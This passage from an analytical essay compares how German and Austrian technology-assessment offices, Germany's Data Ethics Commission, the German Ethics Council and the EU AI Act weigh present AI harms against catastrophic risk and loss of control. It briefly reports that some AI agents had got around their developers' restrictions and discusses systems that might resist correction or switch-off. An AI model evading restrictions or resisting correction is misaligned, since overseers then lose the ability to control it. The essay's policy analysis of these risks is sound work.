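| About 24 hours | Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies have closed. Some care homes and dialysis centres have to move people out. Emergency generators on farms run out of fuel. |
| Two to three days | Federal government networks and most food warehouses exhaust their emergency power. Shop shelves empty within days, and cash becomes scarce. |
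| End of the first week | Insulin, stored blood and dialysis fluid run short. Many people may die, and the region can no longer cope without outside help. |

The most useful findings are about how one failure causes another. Hospitals have generators and stocks, so they hold out longer than other parts of the health system. But patients then come to them from care homes and surgeries that have closed, which threatens to overwhelm the hospitals too. Germany has large legal reserves of oil, and gravity can fill tank lorries without electricity, but it is hard to tell the drivers where to go when the telephones are dead. Modernisation can make things worse. The emergency services' old analogue radio stations had backup power for four to eight hours, but the batteries in the new digital ones were designed to last two.

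Some systems did better than a reader might expect. Large airports could maintain basic operations, and banks and exchanges could still settle payments with one another, although customers could not reach their money. Petermann and colleagues expected both aggression and mutual help among the public, and questioned the common assumption that people would panic or turn on each other. They also called for research on how the public could assist.

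They concluded that the probability of such an outage may be minimal, but that the result would be a "national catastrophe". Even with all its resources, Germany could reduce the damage but not bring it under control, and the state could no longer meet its duty to protect the lives of its citizens. Among other things, they proposed:

- emergency generators and fuel at selected petrol stations
- priority for hospitals when fuel is allocated
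- an examination of whether to equip one disaster-proof food shop for every 10,000 inhabitants
- a pilot project on "islanding", in which small local generators keep supplying an area after the main grid has failed

Both officials and people concerned with global catastrophe have used TAB's *A large-scale and prolonged power blackout* (2011). The report announced that the Bundestag's research and interior committees would hold a joint public discussion of it on 25 May 2011. *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on catastrophic risk publish, calls it the most comprehensive analysis of its kind that the post's author has found. These examples show that the study received attention, but not whether more petrol stations now have generators.

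The study argues that if the power fails, society breaks down within a week, which is the form of argument Nordmann objected to. But the team could establish what would follow a power failure from things that already existed, such as batteries, fuel tanks, delivery routes and laws. They treated the likelihood of the event and its consequences as separate questions, so low probability alone did not prevent a serious assessment.

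Analysts could do much the same for AI. They could assume that hospitals, banks and grid operators had to switch off their AI systems at once because the systems had become dangerous, then ask what would stop working and how long staff could do the work by hand. The answers would depend partly on how many skills people had lost by relying on AI. The study would therefore use the loss of skills, a present harm, as a measure of how well a country could withstand a loss of control over AI.

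The comparison is limited because an AI system that people cannot correct might go on acting against them, while a power cut does not interfere with its own repair. Assessors could use the blackout method to measure how much disruption switching AI off would cause, but not to find out whether people would still be able to switch it off.

### AI studies in Berlin and Vienna

The recent work of the German and Austrian offices contains no AI study of this kind. TAB completed fourteen studies in 2024 and 2025. Two of them, on deepfakes and the analysis of staff data, focused on AI methods. In the same period, TAB also reported on early warning of systemic crises, cyberattacks against the food supply, and gene drives, a genetic technique that could change wild populations irreversibly. TAB was studying both AI and severe or irreversible dangers, but in separate studies.

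The Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW-ITA) regularly provides notes to the Austrian parliament. According to the opening of its *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023, updated November 2024), ChatGPT stirred up "old dreams, hopes and fears" about what AI can do, and also quite concrete fears about its effects on democratic societies. This framing makes worries about powerful AI appear to be an old story and worries about democracy a real problem, before the text gives any evidence on either. It is close to Grunwald's interpretive approach. ÖAW-ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) covers the loss of skills and young people's entry into work.

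| Study | Present harms | Place for catastrophic risk | Proposals or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, deepfakes | Misuse, loss of trust, gaps in the law | None in the guiding question | Discusses technical, state and civil-society responses |
| TAB, staff data in public administration | Algorithmic discrimination | None in the guiding question | Clear criteria, early involvement of staff councils, strict ethical limits |
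| TAB, AI in education | Ethical, legal and teaching problems | None in the guiding question | Completion planned for 2026 |
| TAB, AI in local power systems | Technical and regulatory problems | Security of the power supply | Commissioned in 2024 or 2025 |
| TAB, AI agents | Risks not yet specified | Loss of control would fit | Approved in June 2026 |
| ÖAW-ITA, generative AI | Effects on democracy | Fears about AI's power, as an old theme | Short note, updated in 2024 |
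| ÖAW-ITA, AI and the labour market | Loss of skills, fewer ways into work | Not part of the stated subject | Short note, May 2026 |

Every study with a defined question starts from present uses, and only the one on power systems has an obvious link to a disaster. An author may still raise a larger danger in a later chapter, but the guiding question determines which experts an office hires and what it has to answer at the end.

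The similarity between Berlin and Vienna is also weaker evidence of a European pattern than it looks. Grunwald heads both TAB and the Karlsruhe institute that runs it. The institute works with ÖAW-ITA on the Austrian notes, so the two offices share people and ways of thinking. Offices that rely more on citizen panels, as the Nordic boards have done, may frame their questions differently.

A technology assessment office can take up a new subject without studying its catastrophic risks. TAB's list for 2026/27 includes research with both civilian and military uses. This kind of research can also help someone cause a pandemic, but TAB's announcement presents the subject as a way to strengthen defence and competitiveness. The study of AI agents leaves more room for catastrophic risk, because analysts need to ask who can stop a system that acts on its own before they can say much about its risks.

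The study of power systems could connect the two concerns most directly. TAB is to examine whether AI can make networks of small, local generators more efficient and stable, and what security problems this creates. In 2010 the blackout team recommended such local generation to maintain supply when the main grid fails. If AI comes to run these networks, this backup will depend on software that operators might have to switch off quickly.

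## One scale for all algorithmic risk: the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

TAB's analysts study one subject at a time, so they never have to judge whether a biased staff-rating program is worse than faulty software in a power grid. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a temporary body of sixteen experts that the government set up in July 2018, proposed a way to make such comparisons. Its 240-page report of 23 October 2019 contains 75 recommendations and centers on a single scale for the potential harm of any algorithmic system.

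### How the commission measured harm

The executive summary of the Data Ethics Commission's report described AI as only one kind of algorithmic system. Because AI has much in common with the other kinds, the commission made recommendations for all of them. Wendehorst (2021), one of its two chairs, also spoke of a need to "de-mystify" the technology and clear away misconceptions that science fiction may have inspired, in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. The wide scope is useful because a crude formula can deny someone a loan as unfairly as a neural network can. But people who treat AI as one more kind of software have little reason to ask what only the most advanced systems could do.

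Criticality is the commission's measure of a system's potential for harm. Assessors judge it from how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on:

- the rights at stake, such as privacy, life and physical integrity, or protection from discrimination
- how badly each person could suffer, including harm that is hard to price
- how many people could suffer, and the total harm
- the damage to society as a whole, which may go well beyond the sum of individual harms

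The likelihood of harm depends partly on how large a role the software plays in a decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether they are reversible. Both the likelihood and the severity of harm may also depend on whether the state or a company runs the system, and on how much market power the company has.

This definition leaves room for a catastrophe and lists discrimination alongside loss of life, so it comes close to the shared criteria a body would need to weigh present harms against catastrophic risk. Oddly, the commission counted reversibility among the factors that affect likelihood. If people lost control of AI, the harm would be so severe largely because nobody could reverse it.

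The commission gave no formula for combining likelihood and severity. It asked legislators to work out a detailed scheme and offered five levels as a first stage. The levels are drawn as a pyramid, with harmless systems at the base. Each level from 2 to 4 adds to the duties of the one below.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures, only the quality rules for any product |
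| 2 | Some | A label telling people that an algorithm is in use, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possibly a licence before use |
| 4 | Serious | Stricter supervision and transparency, possibly including published information about the data, the model and the weight of each factor, and a live connection for constant supervision |
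| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

*A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019) gives two examples from the upper levels. Software that shows different people different prices might need a licence, and killer robots would face a ban. Marit Hansen, a commission member and data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, gave a lower-level example in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2020). Few people understand how their email spam filter works, but it moves suspicious messages to a folder they can check, so its mistakes need not harm them. Assessors should therefore judge the software and the people using it as a whole.

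Hansen also said that the members quickly accepted abstract principles and found their differences only in the details, so they worked through concrete use cases. Lawyers were the largest group, and few members had thorough training in ethics. All sixteen members adopted the recommendations by consensus. Working from use cases is a sensible way to reach agreement, but it suits systems whose uses are already known.

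### A drinks machine and a general-purpose model

The software in a drinks vending machine might keep a customer's coin or drop the wrong bottle. These errors may be fairly common, but each causes a small loss to one person that a refund can reverse. The machine therefore belongs at Level 1 under the commission's criteria, and its owner has no special duties. If a hospital used the same machine to dispense medicines, the code could be almost identical, but the level would be much higher because the wrong item could kill a patient.

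In its response to the report, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), the German digital industry association Bitkom complained that ascribing a potential for harm even to the drinks machine's algorithm doesn't create trust. The complaint is weak if it is about red tape, since Level 1 brings no special obligations. Bitkom's broader point was that algorithms aren't dangerous in themselves and that the risk depends on where and how people use them. The commission agreed, as Bitkom acknowledged, and built its scale on that idea.

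The same idea is hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, because they have thousands of uses. One customer asks one of these models to tidy an email, another has it rank job applicants, and a third tries to get help with a biological weapon. These uses could range from Level 1 to Level 5.

If an assessor grades the model by its typical use, it will land near the bottom of the scale, and nobody will examine the rare use that could kill thousands. Grading it by its worst use puts it at the top, where a full ban would also take away the email assistant. The commission's five levels apply to "applications", which suggests that each use would get its own grade. An employer who uses the model to rank applicants would then have to assess that use. But a person who wants a weapon won't publish a risk assessment, and the company that built the model would have no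 duty to look for the dangerous ability before release.

Even a careful risk grade for a model would become outdated. A drinks machine does the same job for its whole working life, but users find new uses for models after release, and developers connect them to tools that let them act as well as answer.

Likelihood is no easier to judge. Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, explains that insurers can calculate the risk of work accidents because they have records of many past ones. For very rare events, such as nuclear power plant failures, experts have to rely on judgement instead. Kusche argues that the risks AI creates are also a matter of judgement, and that calling them "risks" gives that judgement some of the authority of a calculation. This applies especially to loss of control. Expert judgement can still be useful, but two careful assessors could place the same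 model several levels apart, and they would have no record of past cases to settle who was right.

The commission's executive summary contains nothing on strong AI (machines with general, humanlike intelligence) or on people losing control of AI systems. Misuse comes up only in a requirement that AI systems be resilient to "attacks and misuse". This is partly because the members reported three years before ChatGPT. Kusche describes a debate from about the same period in which worries about AI centred on the social effects of systems that may work exactly as intended, rather than on disasters like Chernobyl.

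The commission also drew a distinction that fits loss of control better than its risk levels do. It separated decisions that people make with an algorithm's help, decisions that software shapes so strongly that people have less real freedom to decide, and decisions that a system carries out with no human decision in the individual case. A caseworker who signs whatever the program recommends keeps the formal power to decide but little of the real power. People could lose control of much more capable AI in the same gradual way, without any machine seizing control.

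### The case for grading

AlgorithmWatch, the German campaign group, welcomed some of the commission's ideas but found parts of the report "blurry". It said that there are thousands of existing systems and that several "might fall between categories", as Meyer reported. Any law that sorts systems into risk levels will have borderline cases, and regulators can reduce this problem with guidance and examples. A general-purpose model is a harder case because it fits several categories at once.

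Industry groups objected to the burden. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually defends technology companies, wrote in a statement quoted by Meyer that EU rules on this model would be a blueprint for failure in the digital economy. Hansen answered that rules also help companies, because they then know which guarantees to demand from suppliers, for example in medicine or self-driving cars.

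The best argument for grading is that the alternatives are worse. One set of rules for every algorithm would either overburden harmless software or be too weak for dangerous systems. A strictly precautionary approach might restrict a system before anyone could estimate its harm, which is hard to justify for the great majority of programs. Wendehorst stressed that most algorithmic systems need no regulation at all. Grading by harm also lets legislators avoid arguing over what counts as AI, and it gives critics a stated reason to dispute when they think a system is at the wrong level.

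These are strong reasons to grade uses, but they do not show that grading is enough. *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, a paper by experts from the German AI network Plattform Lernende Systeme, takes a similar view of the European version and calls criticality a "necessary but not sufficient" building block for trustworthy AI.

### From five levels to the AI Act

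The Data Ethics Commission wanted the EU to write its scheme into a regulation covering all algorithmic systems. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which had four risk levels. It would leave minimal-risk systems unregulated and ban those with unacceptable risk. In between, some systems would have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

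Wendehorst reacted mostly favourably but warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours hid "very important differences". The proposal relied more on companies' own checks, paid little attention to consumers and gave affected people no individual rights. The Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover the killer robots that Meyer mentioned as candidates for a ban.

Wendehorst divided the risks in the proposal into two groups. Safety risks were death, injury and damage to property from unsafe products. Fundamental rights risks were discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and "loss of control", caused by bad decisions and the exercise of power based on AI. Listed with those harms, "loss of control" seems to mean that people lose control over their own affairs, not over a machine. Bitkom had used the German equivalent, *Kontrollverlust*, for people's fears about their data. A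 search for "loss of control" in such documents can therefore return passages that are not about catastrophic risk.

As in the German scheme, the tier depends on the use. The European Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, exempt some narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk rules. One example is software that sorts school or university applications by the required grade. Officials can make such fine distinctions only when they know what a system is for.

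The 2021 proposal had no separate category for general-purpose models. Legislators added one before they adopted the Act in 2024, including a class of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when developers have used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Because the test concerns what the model can do, nobody has to predict every use before classifying it. But computing power is only a rough measure of capability, since a better training method can produce a dangerous ability with less computing.

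The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI safety experts and civil society organisations, helped draft it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The safety camp thus directly helped write European rules, through expert working groups rather than an ethics council.

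CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the procedure. A company identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are. It must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber operations
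- harmful manipulation

The company should also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

### One statute, two systems

The Act has no rule for deciding whether a biased hiring program is more or less serious than a model with a small chance of escaping control, so it does not give regulators a single scale to apply first to uses and then to models. Both parts of the Act are about risk, and the code repeats the German pairing of likelihood and severity, but almost all risk management is based on that pairing, so it does not show that the two parts share a scale.

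| | Risk tiers | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | A particular use of AI | A general-purpose model |
| Reason for inclusion | The purpose of the system | The capabilities of the model |
| Who draws the line | Legislators define the banned and high-risk uses | Companies judge whether each risk is acceptable |
| Main concern | Safety and rights where people use the system | Large-scale harm that the model makes possible |

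The AI Act is therefore better described as two systems in one statute. Under the four tests, it admits both concerns and attaches duties to both, but it has no common scale for weighing them. Manipulation is the clearest overlap, since the Act bans some manipulative uses and the code requires companies to assess whether their models could manipulate people on a large scale.

For a hiring program built on one of the most advanced models, the rules on high-risk uses focus on unfair treatment of applicants. The developer of the underlying model must always ask whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. Discrimination is not among the four risks that the code names, so the code covers it only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

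The separation has the practical advantage that companies following the code have to examine loss of control even if no one considers it more urgent than biased software. In the German Ethics Council, by contrast, every AI question competes with nursing care and neurotechnology for a place on the agenda.

The disadvantage appears when many ordinary uses together create a danger. A thousand hospitals, banks and grid operators might each use the same model for a minor task. Each could be right to place its own use in a low tier, yet together they might be unable to switch the model off without stopping essential services. The German commission's criterion of damage to society as a whole would cover this case. Under the Act, no single user has to add up the effects, and the developer would have to recognise such dependence as a systemic risk that the code does not name.

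## The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion: authorship as the measure of AI

The German Ethics Council's opinion of 20 March 2023 judges AI by whether handing a task to a machine expands or diminishes human authorship, whereas the Data Ethics Commission sorted algorithmic systems by the harm they could do. The council uses "authorship" (*Autorschaft*) to mean that people originate their own actions and are responsible for them. A program that calculates every welfare payment correctly could still do badly by this measure if the officials who use it no longer decide anything.

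The measure suits the question the council received. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), Wolfgang Schäuble asked in October 2020 for an opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines, to complement two parliamentary inquiries, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital workplace. By the council's account, he did not ask how dangerous AI might become. The council answered in about 400 pages, basing its judgements about hospitals and schools on a theory of what it means to act.

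### From intention to authorship

The argument has six steps:

1. An action in the strict sense is something a person does intentionally, for a purpose and under control.
2. Machines have no intentions.
3. Machines therefore do not act, even when their operations change the world.
4. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people who develop, sell and use the machines.
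5. Delegating tasks to machines nevertheless changes what people can do and what they can answer for.
6. The ethical question about any use of AI is therefore whether it expands or diminishes human authorship.

Most of this depends on the claim that machines have no intentions. In its chapter on action, the Deutscher Ethikrat introduced the claim as an assumption and reasoned that if machines do not operate for a purpose, nobody can attribute actions to them in the strict sense. It then recommended reserving the word "action" for humans, so that the class of actors does not grow without limit. This is partly a proposal about how to use a word, and there may be good reasons to accept it, but it gives no basis for predicting what a machine will do.

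The council broke responsibility down into five questions: who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before which authority and under which norm. Software can never be the "who". A person can be responsible even for unintended results. For example, if a programmer makes a foreseeable and avoidable mistake that later causes a self-driving car to injure someone, the council regards the mistake as negligence for which the programmer must answer.

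Authorship also requires that people could have decided otherwise. Some neuroscientists have doubted that people have this freedom, because the brain's motor centre starts preparing a movement before a person consciously decides to move. The council replied that such findings allow several interpretations and do not refute human freedom. It saw a related threat in the idea that the mind is just an algorithm, because people who believed this would have no reason to hold one another responsible.

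### Narrow, broad and strong AI

The council distinguished three kinds of AI. Narrow AI simulates human abilities in a single domain, such as reading X-rays. Broad AI works across several domains. The council saw language systems such as GPT-3 as becoming broader because they could write about anything, though they could still only take in and produce language. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking by having mental states, insight and emotions. Narrow and broad AI differ in degree, but strong AI would be different in kind.

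Under the council's definitions, a system that outperformed people at science, military planning and computer hacking but had no inner life would be broad AI rather than strong AI, however powerful it became. This distinction makes little difference to someone worried about a catastrophic loss of control.

The council cared about inner life because it rejected the view that a mental state is only a pattern of behaviour. It cited the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it. If pain were only behaviour, these people could not be in pain. The council also used John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the right replies in a table. People outside may think the person understands Chinese, but only whoever wrote the table does. The council concluded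 that software, too, can give good answers without understanding anything.

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) based its next argument on the human body. People perceive the world through a body that feels and moves, and that body also lets them form bonds and put themselves in someone else's place. The brain develops through these experiences, within a culture, so human reason is always "embodied". Making sense of an experience requires some personal involvement in it. According to the opinion's English summary, this is why nobody can simulate thinking as such, which implies a limit to how far AI can develop.

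The council thus made two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a simulation of understanding is not understanding. The Chinese room thought experiment supports this, but it does not show a limit on machine performance, because it assumes that the room's answers are good. The second is that machines cannot fully simulate human thinking. This is partly a prediction about performance, and the argument from the body supports it only for some tasks. A machine without a body may be a poor companion for a dying patient, but it does not need a body to find a weakness in a bank's software. The council noted that machines were already clearly better than people at chess and Go.

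Members attached no dissenting vote, but a footnote in the German text records a disagreement over how far to extend the statement that the systems under discussion lack genuine understanding. Some took it to apply only to present systems and those of the foreseeable future, while others thought it held in principle. On the day of publication, the council's chair gave journalists a firmer conclusion than some members had accepted. Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, asked whether there could be strong machine intelligence equal to human intelligence and whether future machines could act with full intention, and her short answer was "no".

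### What the council wrote about superintelligence

The council dealt with superintelligence in one sentence, in its chapter on the concept of AI. It noted that people had recently used the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "super-intelligence", above all in discussions of transhumanism and the singularity, but said these terms would play no role in what followed. The council describes transhumanists as wanting to use technology to overcome the limits of human existence, for example by copying a brain into software.

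In a footnote to the same sentence, the council explained the singularity as a possible turning point after which AI could surpass human intelligence in every respect and go on developing itself "uncontrolled". The council included this description of loss of control only to explain the word, and did not discuss whether such a loss could happen or how anyone might prevent it. In its chapter on the history of AI, the council came closest to asking whether people should build such systems. It reported there that philosophers had doubted whether general or strong AI could become reality, and whether it should.

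Neither of these chapters mentions human extinction or *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control). The chapters on critical infrastructure and on misuse, where a reader might also look for these topics, do not mention them either.

The council gave no reason for leaving superintelligence out, but its grouping of the term with transhumanism suggests one. It treated transhumanism as an attack on the humanist view of people as free and responsible. Julian Nida-Rümelin, who led the working group with Judith Simon, told the press conference that the council was opposing two errors: seeing humans as highly developed machines, and seeing AI as human. To someone opposing these errors, superintelligence looks like a mistaken idea about minds. Armin Grunwald, also a member in 2023, had treated it much the same way in his 2019 lecture.

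But people can fear powerful AI without wanting to copy their brains into a machine. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of AI, predicts that algorithms will increasingly optimise themselves, up to a superhuman level. That prediction concerns what algorithms will be able to do, so a critic can accept it and still agree with the council that no algorithm has a mind.

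In their prepared statements, the three members who presented the opinion, Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon, spoke about cancer diagnosis, vocabulary lessons, social media and welfare decisions. None of them mentioned extinction or superintelligence. The pause letter came out two days later, so they were not avoiding a question the public was already asking.

### The measure at work: child protection

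The council applied its measure to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. In each field it asked whether AI expands people's options, reduces them or replaces people. Public administration is the clearest example, because officials have power over people who cannot go elsewhere.

Software that estimates whether a child is in danger at home can make two kinds of mistake. It may miss a child who needs protection, or it may lead officials to take a child away from a family without good reason. Adjusting the software to make one mistake rarer tends to make the other more common, so somebody has to decide which is worse. The Deutscher Ethikrat pointed out that this happens while developers are still building the software. As a result, people can mistake a moral decision about families for a technical setting.

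Social workers often rely on intuition, and the software can expand their authorship by giving them evidence that confirms or corrects it. But people tend to trust a computer's recommendation more readily than a colleague's (automation bias), so a social worker may end up approving every recommendation without checking it. The family may lose even more. If the program is biased, they lose opportunities for no good reason, and they may also lose the conversation in which they could have explained their situation. The council wanted the effects on each group assessed, since software can give one group more options while taking them from another.

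A real case is AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts unemployed people's chances of finding work. Critics said it served a restrictive budget policy and neglected what each person needed. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, because even if the system correctly predicted that someone had poor chances, officials would still have to decide whether to give that person more help or less.

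The council made nine recommendations for public administration. One concerned the burden of justification. Officials usually have to justify departing from a program's recommendation, which makes it safer to follow the program. The council wanted the government to examine the opposite rule, under which officials would have to justify following the program's advice. It also called for binding quality standards, and for effective rights to see the basis of a decision and object to it. It said officials should pay more attention to the individual case the more a decision affects someone's legal position.

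Simon gave a reason for this at the press conference. Even if software predicts with 99% certainty that a person will commit a crime, nobody can know whether that person is the one in a hundred who will not.

Authorship is a useful measure here because it reveals a harm that accuracy figures miss. A program can make fewer mistakes than people and still leave nobody who really decides. The measure is less useful when the benefits and losses are both large. If a program saved more children but gradually made social workers worse at judging for themselves, the council's measure would show that both effects matter, but not which should count for more.

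The council also came close to discussing loss of control in this field. Its English summary refers to the "dystopian vision" of an "algocracy", in which autonomous software systems exercise state rule over people. It describes a worst case in which technical systems reach "potentially existential conclusions" and nobody can identify their errors any longer. "Existential" here refers to effects on individual lives, such as losing an income, not to human extinction. But people worried about catastrophic risk would recognise this gradual transfer of control to software.

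### The ten overarching topics

In the last part of the opinion, the council made a recommendation on each of ten topics that matter in all four fields. Most of these topics are about present harms.

| Topic | Main concern | Recommendation in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Options for action | Authorship in general | Set clear aims and responsibilities, then check the real effects |
| 2. Knowledge and predictions | Responsibility passing from people to software | Put a person with the power and duty to decide at the end of the process |
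| 3. Statistical sorting | Present harm | Study the long-term effects and keep case-by-case decisions |
| 4. Human skills | Present harm, with a link to large-scale risk | Monitor losses of skill and train people |
| 5. Privacy and surveillance | Present harm | Limit the tracking of online behaviour and the trade in personal data |
| 6. Use of data | Present harm and missed benefits | Make it easier to use data for the common good while protecting privacy |
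| 7. Critical infrastructure | Large-scale risk | Strengthen resilience and offer alternatives |
| 8. Path dependency and misuse | Large-scale risk | Consider long-term effects and dual use from the start |
| 9. Bias and discrimination | Present harm | Create or expand well-equipped supervisory bodies |
| 10. Transparency and control | Both | Set standards for each task, audience and context |

The council gave its most concrete examples when discussing present harms. In its example of bias, police software marks a district as high-risk because of past crimes, so officers patrol it more and record more crimes there. The new records seem to confirm the prediction. Removing a sensitive detail such as religion from the data may not prevent bias, since software can often infer it from where people live or what they read. The council also warned that people may avoid looking up depression online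 if they fear that an insurer could find out. This is a chilling effect, in which people change their behaviour because they think someone may be watching.

One sentence about bias differs between the English summary and the German text. In the English, complex systems could "harbour an explicit intention to discriminate", which would give machines the intentions that the council denies them. In the German, people could hide such intentions in a system, which fits the council's argument because the intention is still a person's. Safety researchers also worry about harmful goals that a system acquires in training without anyone putting them there. The council's vocabulary has no obvious word for these goals, since they are not a person's intentions and, in the council's view, machines have none.

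The council described how infrastructure failures could become catastrophic. Operators increasingly control power grids and other essential services through the internet, a "quasi nervous system" that joins them into one huge network. A cyberattack or technical failure can therefore spread much further than it could when the services were separate. People overlook this risk because the systems nearly always work. If AI helps to run them, errors and attacks become harder to detect. The council wrote that severe economic crises and even a collapse of state order were "not impossible", and that ethical precaution required strategies for digital blackouts.

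This is close to the reasoning of TAB's blackout study. The recommendation on skills is too, since the council warned societies not to delegate so much that they become too vulnerable when technology fails.

The chapter on misuse starts with decisions that are hard to undo, such as the keyboard layout, still in use, that engineers designed to stop mechanical typewriters from jamming. People also find new uses for a technology once it is in place, as when police investigators in Singapore used data from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The council then turns to dual use, the possibility that the same research or technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, including terrorism, and cites its 2014 opinion on biosecurity. It gives no example in this chapter of AI helping someone build a weapon, although the reference to biosecurity leads directly to that subject.

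### Loss of control without intention

A critic can accept the council's whole theory of action and still fear losing control of AI. People lose control of a system if it keeps steering events towards some result despite their attempts to stop it, whether or not it intends anything in the council's sense. A Go program, for example, can beat human players without having intentions.

The council's own technical chapter supports this objection. It explains reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm receives feedback on whether each attempt brings it closer to a goal. A step away from the goal can still be useful if it serves a better long-term strategy. This describes goal-directed behaviour without claiming that the algorithm has a mind. By 2026, AI agents were pursuing goals in this sense, and some had got around their developers' restrictions.

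This also weakens the council's 2023 forecast that generally intelligent behaviour was still a long way off, even in purely functional terms, and would require a humanoid robot. The argument about minds does not depend on that forecast, but the decision to leave out superintelligence is harder to defend without it.

The council's best reply is that its theory keeps people responsible. If a machine cannot bear responsibility, a company whose AI agent breaks into another firm's computers cannot blame the agent. The council made a similar point about deep learning systems, whose workings even experts cannot fully follow. Manufacturers or users can bear full responsibility for such a system without knowing exactly how it reaches its results, because they chose to put it into use. They then have to explain why its opacity is acceptable.

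Applied to advanced AI, this rule would require a company to justify releasing a system it might not be able to control. The signatories of the pause letter, who came largely from outside the ethics camp, also wanted liability for harm. The council's theory of action is useful to both camps here because it does not count machines as actors.

However, if a company loses control of an AI system, knowing who is responsible does not restore control, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to decide the case. The council did distinguish responsibility for past actions from responsibility for what may happen in future, which people have to exercise under uncertainty. But a company can meet its responsibility for the future only if it asks whether its system might resist correction, and the council did not ask that question.

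The council could have done so without changing its theory, because an AI system that people cannot switch off would diminish the authorship of everyone it affects, which is a serious wrong by the council's own measure.

Unlike the Data Ethics Commission's criticality, authorship has no scale. Policymakers can use it to show that a biased welfare decision and an uncontrollable AI system are bad in a related way, but not to decide how much to spend on guarding against a small chance of an uncontrollable system when biased decisions happen every day.

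### The opinion against the four tests

On the first test, the agenda, the council included present harms fully but catastrophic risk only in part. It discussed infrastructure collapse and terrorist misuse but left out superintelligence. The four fields it chose also narrowed the agenda, because all are civilian. The council knew that AI had military uses, since the programme of its 2017 conference on autonomous systems (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2017) included a forum on autonomous weapons. Steffen Augsberg, who chaired that forum, was still a council member in 2023.

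The opinion does better than the EU's AI Act on the second test, shared criteria. The council wanted stronger infrastructure and wanted social workers to check recommendations, both to protect people's ability to act. This purpose connects the two concerns, but without a scale, a reader cannot see why one should weigh more than the other.

The recommendations are more uneven. The council made 49, including those for the four fields, and only the two on infrastructure and misuse deal mainly with large-scale risk. Both are vague. In its discussion of infrastructure, the council called for strategies against digital blackouts, but in the recommendation that follows it left these out and asked in general terms for resilience and then for independent public communication platforms. On misuse, the council recommended examining dual use but did not specify who should do it or what should happen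 if they find a danger. By contrast, the proposal that officials justify following a program is specific enough for a ministry to try.

The council struck the same balance in its press release, where it listed bias, dependency, misuse of technology and the loss of skills as things to avoid (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023). Two of these could lead to a catastrophe, but a journalist would have had to read far into the opinion to learn that the council had considered a collapse of state order.

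The council thanked nine outside experts. Four of them, including the machine-learning researchers Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge, spoke at a public hearing in February 2021 about current and foreseeable developments in AI. Others advised on schools, medical diagnosis, law and computer science. The bibliography includes two reports by AlgorithmWatch and work on how data can disadvantage particular groups, so research close to the ethics camp reached the council. None of the nine is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk from AI, so the members apparently decided to leave out superintelligence without advice from a specialist in its dangers.

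## Whether an ethics of human dignity can take in catastrophic risk

The German Ethics Council's concept of authorship is close to the older principle of human dignity. Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares dignity inviolable, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also begins with it. The principle applies easily to discrimination and surveillance, because both wrong particular people. It is less clear whether dignity also gives a state reason to guard against an unlikely catastrophe, and German court rulings support both answers.

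### Dignity as a working rule

Immanuel Kant gave the principle its best-known form in 1785. His formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A patient uses a surgeon as a means of getting well, but not merely as a means, because the surgeon has agreed to operate and could refuse. A surgeon who killed one patient to get organs for five others would be using that patient merely as a means.

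In the 1950s the German legal scholar Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea of dignity into a legal test known as the object formula. Under this test, the state violates a person's dignity when it reduces them to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula, and its judges decide case by case whether the state has denied someone's standing as a person with rights.

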